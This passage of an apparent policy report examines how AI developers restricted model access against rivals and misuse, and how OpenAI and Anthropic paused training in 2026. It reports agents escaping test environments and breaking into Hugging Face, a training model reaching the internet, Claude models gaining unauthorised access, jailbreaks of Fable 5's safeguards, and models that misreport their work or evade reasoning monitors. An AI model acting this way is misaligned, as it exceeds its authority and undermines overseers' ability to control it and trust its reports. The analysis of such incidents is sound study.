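| Anthropic's withdrawal from Windsurf | June 2025 | Expected purchase by OpenAI; scarce compute | Rivals |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies | September 2025 | National security; distillation | Both |
| Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners only | April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Misuse |
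| Fable 5's limit on frontier development | June 2026 | Unsafe development elsewhere | Rivals |
| OpenAI's decision on Cursor | August 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | Rivals |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities for selected users only | September 2026 | Cyberattacks | Misuse |

One difference between the two kinds of limit is whether a trustworthy user can get an exemption. Anthropic has verification programmes for organisations doing legitimate work in cyber security and the life sciences. In August 2026 it also narrowed Fable 5's biology filter so that the model could help more with everyday health questions and clinical work (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Its help pages describe no such programme for frontier model development, so a university with a good safety record can't apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 introduces the model's safeguards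 as measures against "misuse by bad actors", with biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples, a description that doesn't fit the limit on frontier development well.

A limit aimed at misuse can still hold back rivals. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Most customers could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 appeared in June. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since at least March, so Anthropic had a head start over most rivals of at least two months and probably more. But slowing rivals was unlikely to be its main aim, because it chose Google, one of its closest competitors, as a partner in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

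### When a government closes access

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model anywhere in the world, a far stricter limit than Anthropic had set on Fable 5. They also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

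The government acted because of possible misuse. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that this revealed no unusual ability. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took Fable 5 away from users but left them other models that could do the same thing. Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted.

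The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer standard than blocking a technique in over 99% of cases.

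The order shows how much harm a limit based on nationality can do, although it was not aimed at competitors. It cut off allies and American customers as well as Chinese developers. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, which could have slowed the leader's own research. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that countries have a strong incentive to build their own top models when they see the US government close access to American ones. If they do, a policy meant to protect the American lead could create more followers. The government's interest in model access continued after Fable 5. The same article reports that OpenAI had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

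Policies against distillation would target rivals more directly. In one of their 23 proposals for the US government, Fist and colleagues call for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair business practices), the Justice Department, the bureau that runs export controls and CAISI to help companies counter it. The choice of agencies suggests that a government could treat distillation as unfair competition, as a crime or as an export. Under each approach, somebody would have to show who sent the requests and what they did with the answers. The definition of distillation would also have to exclude ordinary customers, many of whom legitimately train small models on a larger one's output.

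### What withholding a model costs

A leader that sells nothing to its rivals gives up revenue that could have bought more chips. How much it loses depends mostly on how many other customers it must also refuse.

If revenue is proportional to traffic, a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would risk at most $3 million a year by imposing a limit that affects 0.03% of traffic. The loss would be smaller than that, because many of the affected users would pay for the substitute model. But if the limit drove away 0.1% of organisations altogether, and these spent ten times as much as the average customer, the developer would lose $100 million a year.

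Withholding the model from everyone costs much more. If a new model would have brought in 30% of revenue, keeping it internal for three months costs up to $750 million in lost sales. The developer can instead use the chips that would have served those customers for research. If serving customers takes half of the revenue, these chips are worth $375 million, and the net loss is $375 million. At about $3 per chip-hour, the price implied by the PostTrainBench costs, $375 million pays for about 57,000 chips for three months. Withholding a model therefore gives the developer more research compute now and less later.

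A follower that already has a good AI of its own may catch up less than three weeks sooner by renting a better one, according to the earlier calculation from Kwa's estimates. A developer with a large lead would probably not pay $375 million to prevent that. It might if it believed its AI was about to accelerate research dramatically, because three weeks could then make a large difference in capability.

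The calculation also assumes that the lost revenue doesn't go to a competitor. If another developer sells a similar model, some customers will buy that one instead, so a leader that withholds a model on its own may help pay for its nearest rival's chips. The risk is smaller when nobody can match the leader's model, or when every leading developer withholds similar models at the same time. A narrow limit like the one in Fable 5 mostly avoids this problem, but it leaves rivals free to rent the model for any use not on the restricted list.

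### Whether any rival slowed down

Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that any of these limits slowed a competitor. Most of the evidence is about access, and some of it suggests that rivals got around the limits. Anthropic's regional ban did not prevent the distillation campaigns that the company later reported, though it may have made them more expensive or less reliable. OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf fell through, so that case can't show what happens to a rival that loses access to a leader's model.

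The June suspension of Fable 5 looks more like an experiment, but a poor one. Users lost the model for 19 days, far too short a time for any effect to show up in measurements of the lag between developers. Everyone lost access at once, so there are no rivals that kept it to compare with those that didn't. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models throughout.

Anthropic's early figures on how much data distillers lost to its new safeguards come closest to showing that a limit works, but they don't show what happened to the rivals' models. There are no similar figures for the limit on frontier development. Anthropic could supply some, since its records should show which organisations triggered the classifier and whether they then stopped, rephrased their requests or carried on with Opus.

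## What developers did about safety while rivals were close

In 2025 and 2026, none of the leading developers could keep rivals from catching up, so each had to decide how much care it could take without falling behind. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and the leading closed developers overtook one another every few weeks.

Developers' policies allowed them to take fewer precautions if rivals took fewer. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training and releases several times, even though rivals were close enough to benefit.

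### Rivals in the safety policies

Anthropic says it used to promise adequate safeguards for its models whatever other developers did. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, replaced that promise with three that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
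| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

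Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

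The table doesn't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, and Anthropic has not promised any delay in that case. It argues that the total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also says this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its unconditional promise because of a race it expected, before a rival had forced it to.

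Anthropic has put some limits on this reasoning. If it goes ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic must then publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

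The promise to delay while in the lead has probably never applied. In August 2026, Anthropic still didn't believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, and none of its research ran without human involvement. Even if Anthropic had a highly capable model, it would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one too, since a typical lead lasts about seven weeks. Under this policy, a developer that loses its lead no longer has to delay, as critics of selling AI to rivals would predict.

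According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a second justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. The new policy keeps some of that incentive for a leading developer, which has a duty to delay only if it declares its model highly capable and accepts that it is well ahead. The developer has a lot of discretion in both judgments. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research already required assessments more subjective than it would like.

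OpenAI's policy depends on what a rival does, regardless of how close the rival is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards in one area, such as cyber security, if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
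- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

Followers' progress could therefore weaken OpenAI's safeguards even if its lead stayed the same. Suppose a follower eight months behind publishes the weights of a dangerously capable model. Anyone can remove that model's safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that its own safeguards now prevent less harm. The first condition might not stop OpenAI from relaxing them, because once a dangerous model is public, any one company's change adds little to the total risk. The third condition is easy to meet if the other developer has no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards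 are sufficient, so rivals can influence its decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It warned that whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what the other developers did.

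### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In early August, OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

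OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The rating means that Astra, given suitable tools, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with stronger safeguards.

Later that month, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. By 17 November it had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior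 Release* (2026).

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than planned.

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports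 that he said no safety incident had caused this delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, and he said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face breach; Astra's cyber ability | About two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
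| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments, summer | Followed breaches by Claude models | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Followed a model's escape to the internet | At most about eight weeks | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Model exceeded its authority | Successor released on 17 November | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
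| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident; stricter standard | At least six weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The companies attributed these decisions to their own models' behaviour and hardly mentioned competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to citing them in August, when he spoke of urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was a good time to slow down. By late September, a broader push to slow development was under way in the industry, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

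A pause in training puts a developer's lead at risk because rivals keep improving their models in the meantime. Cancelling a release mainly costs revenue, because the developer can still use the model, or an improved version, for its own research. Staff at both companies told Axios that some of their new models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A company that kept such a model internal could lengthen its lead. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate its risks.

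It is also unclear how much cancelling GPT-6.1 improved safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, even though poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. These comparisons are with the older GPT-6, so the extra weeks may still have made GPT-6.2 Astra safer than GPT-6.1 would have been.

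OpenAI made more progress on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, says that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI admits that its requirements slow its releases.

The pauses are fairly good evidence that a company with close rivals can still choose to delay, but weaker evidence that competition has no effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had problems at about the same time, so each could slow down while its nearest rival was doing the same. That resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Both companies also had commercial reasons to act, because businesses are unlikely to give important work to an agent that ignores its limits, and another breach might have brought stricter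 regulation.

The November delay is harder to explain this way, since no incident preceded it and OpenAI had just released a new model. The six-week delay is equal to most of the 51 days that typically pass between new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, which made a delay easier to afford, and its smaller-scale research continued. Amodei says that research will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

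### Chips and people

Outsiders can see a pause more easily than they can see how much a developer spends on safety. The clearest recent figure comes from OpenAI's new monitoring system, which checks the model's internal activity at every token and adds roughly 20% to the compute a run needs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now requires the system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol models. OpenAI has also used it since 7 August whenever Astra works with tools.

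With a fixed number of chips, a monitoring overhead of 20% turns a 10-week training run into a 12-week run. Monitoring then takes a sixth of the chips' time, or about two months in a year of continuous training. That is roughly four times as long as the two-week pause in August, though the monitoring attracted less attention. The benefit seems considerable. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident with the new safeguards, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew about.

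Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026. It has since moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. These moves show that a developer can reassign people quickly, but without the size of each team before and after, they don't show what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety.

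The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. If that is right, the pressure came more from investors than from a rival's progress, and OpenAI could have faced it even with a long lead.

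The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit concerned with extreme risks, graded developers' safety practices and disclosures in July 2025. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The grades predate the pauses of 2026, and because they cover disclosures, a company could improve its grade by publishing more without spending more on safety.

None of these figures shows how safety investment changes as a lead shrinks. Measuring that would require a developer to report the same measure, such as safety's share of research compute, every quarter while its lead both grew and shrank. Even then, the results could mislead if a breach coincided with a rival's advance.

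Competition may also affect which kinds of safety work a company pays for. Anthropic used part of its delay to fix over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and to train sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal. OpenAI strengthened its protection against distillation in GPT-6.2. Such work reduces misuse, but it also keeps rivals from taking the company's technology. A developer that fears rivals will catch up therefore has an extra reason to do this work, but not to test whether its model deceives people.

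Protection against copying has become more important as models have improved. In October 2024, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect models at its lower security level against distillation, because those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. Less than two years later, distillation was central to its case against Chinese developers.

### Whether a longer lead would help

Anthropic makes the main case for seeking a longer lead in its May 2026 paper on the United States and China. The company warns that a close race would weaken testing and regulation, and argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

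The paper gives some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. CAISI found that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to want the more careful developers to lead, but it doesn't show that a bigger lead would make them more careful.

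A national lead is also different from a company's lead. If Chinese developers fell 24 months behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be within weeks of one another, and each could lose customers by pausing. For example, the promise to delay in Anthropic's policy applies only if no competitor will soon have a comparable model, so a long lead over China wouldn't trigger it while OpenAI was close behind. A national lead would help mainly if American developers used it to slow down together.

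Some critics think trying to get ahead makes the race worse. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talking about AI as a race can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners. If each side believes the other is seeking a decisive advantage, each has a reason to speed up. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, but the same paper calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

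Anthropic could answer that chip controls lengthen the lead by slowing the follower, without requiring the leader to go faster. That makes controls safer than a plan that relies on American developers speeding up. But the follower can respond by spending more on its own chips or stealing what it can't buy. It may also refuse to discuss limits that would keep it well behind.

Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to engage more productively on safety if the American lead is large. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, when China's measured lag was still well under a year. So a lead of 12 to 24 months isn't necessary to start talks, though it might be necessary for them to achieve anything.

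Another objection is that a leader won't use its lead to improve safety. A company that is ahead can earn more by releasing its model at once or using it to get further ahead. Anthropic's policy makes a specific promise to do otherwise if it has a significant lead, but Anthropic decides for itself whether the lead is significant, and it can change the policy before the promise ever applies. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Those changes were mostly small, and some strengthened outside review. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise of adequate safeguards before that promise had forced a long pause.

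The 2026 pauses partly answer this objection. If companies will delay training for six weeks with a rival close behind, they would presumably delay longer with a larger lead. But they might also feel less urgency, since part of the pressure came from incidents and public attention. They would then spend most of the 12 to 24 months on products.

### Using a lead of a few months

A lead of a few months could still be useful if the developer slowed down at the right time. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who proposed the earlier rule of thumb on research speed, describes several scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). They differ partly in whether the leading company is willing to use its lead to work on safety.

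Suppose a developer can delay for a total of three months. If it stops early, its AI is less dangerous but also less useful for safety research, so its staff must do most of the work themselves. If it waits until AI can do much of that research, as agents already can for faults that have good tests, it gets far more done each month. But if it waits too long, it may have to rely on models that could deceive it about their own safety. The best time to stop is probably when the AI can do a good deal of safety research and people can still check the results. A developer could easily miss this period if progress were fast.

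It would also have to prepare in advance, because three months is too short to hire researchers, build a monitoring system and agree on which tests the model must pass before training resumes. Anthropic's November delay suggests that in about six weeks a developer can move staff between teams, repair security flaws and isolate its clusters. Anthropic already knew how to do most of these things. Finding a reliable way to detect deception could take much longer, and nobody knows how long.

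How long a leader can pause also depends on which rival it fears. In Gan's catch-up model, a follower that does all its own research catches a paused leader in half the time it takes a follower that relies mostly on diffusion. A pause by Anthropic is therefore much riskier when the rival is OpenAI than when it is a developer that depends on distilling Claude.

### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The letter would not slow anyone down by itself. Even if the government agreed, a developer that feared rivals catching up would be no better off until there was a way to check that others had slowed down too.

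Fist and colleagues, in their report on automated AI research, say the letter is compatible with many policies. They propose shifting staff and compute out of the riskiest automated research, which would depend on thresholds set in advance and on government incentives. Progress under this proposal could still be much faster than today. One of their criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. A voluntary pause by one company clearly fails to meet it.

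They also propose research on verification, including a data centre built so that outsiders can confirm what its chips are doing. Much of this would have to exist before China and the United States could trust each other to slow down. In the meantime, they want American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without those countries' help.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

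A leader that underestimates its lead may cut back on safety unnecessarily. Even without any agreement on speed, evaluators at a rival could correct the mistake if they were allowed to say how fast the rival was moving. If they report only on safety rules, each company will still have to guess how fast its rivals are moving. Evaluators also can't report on companies that don't give them access.

An agreement on pace would do more to remove the fear, but companies have little power to make one. Each could gain by breaking it, and competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk violating antitrust law. In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei therefore called for federal legislation. Under his proposal, according to UA.News, companies would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or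 licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Unlike a limit on speed, such a limit would make a leader that had reached it wait while followers caught up. The leader wouldn't need to fear being passed, though, as long as the limit also applied to the followers.

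Developers want others to slow down too because they lose less ground when a delay is shared. If Anthropic alone delayed by six weeks, it would give up nearly all of a typical lead among closed developers. If a law delayed all American developers by six weeks, none of them would lose ground to another. They would give up between a sixth and a third of their lead over the best open models, assuming that lead is four to eight months.

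Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is the only one of these efforts that most of the leading American developers have joined. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

| Effort | What it adds | Effect on a developer that fears being caught |
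|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | A request for tools to slow development | None until the tools exist |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Evaluators inside companies | May reveal whether a rival is speeding up |
| White House Accord, September | Audits and internal controls | Rivals bear similar costs, but can go as fast as they like |
| Amodei's second essay, November | A proposed federal law | Would slow American rivals too, but not foreign ones |

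The accord may still protect some safety spending. A company that pays for auditors and controls gives up less if its main competitors pay for them too. But if an audit finds a problem that takes two months to fix, the company decides alone whether to wait, and the accord doesn't require its rivals to wait as well.
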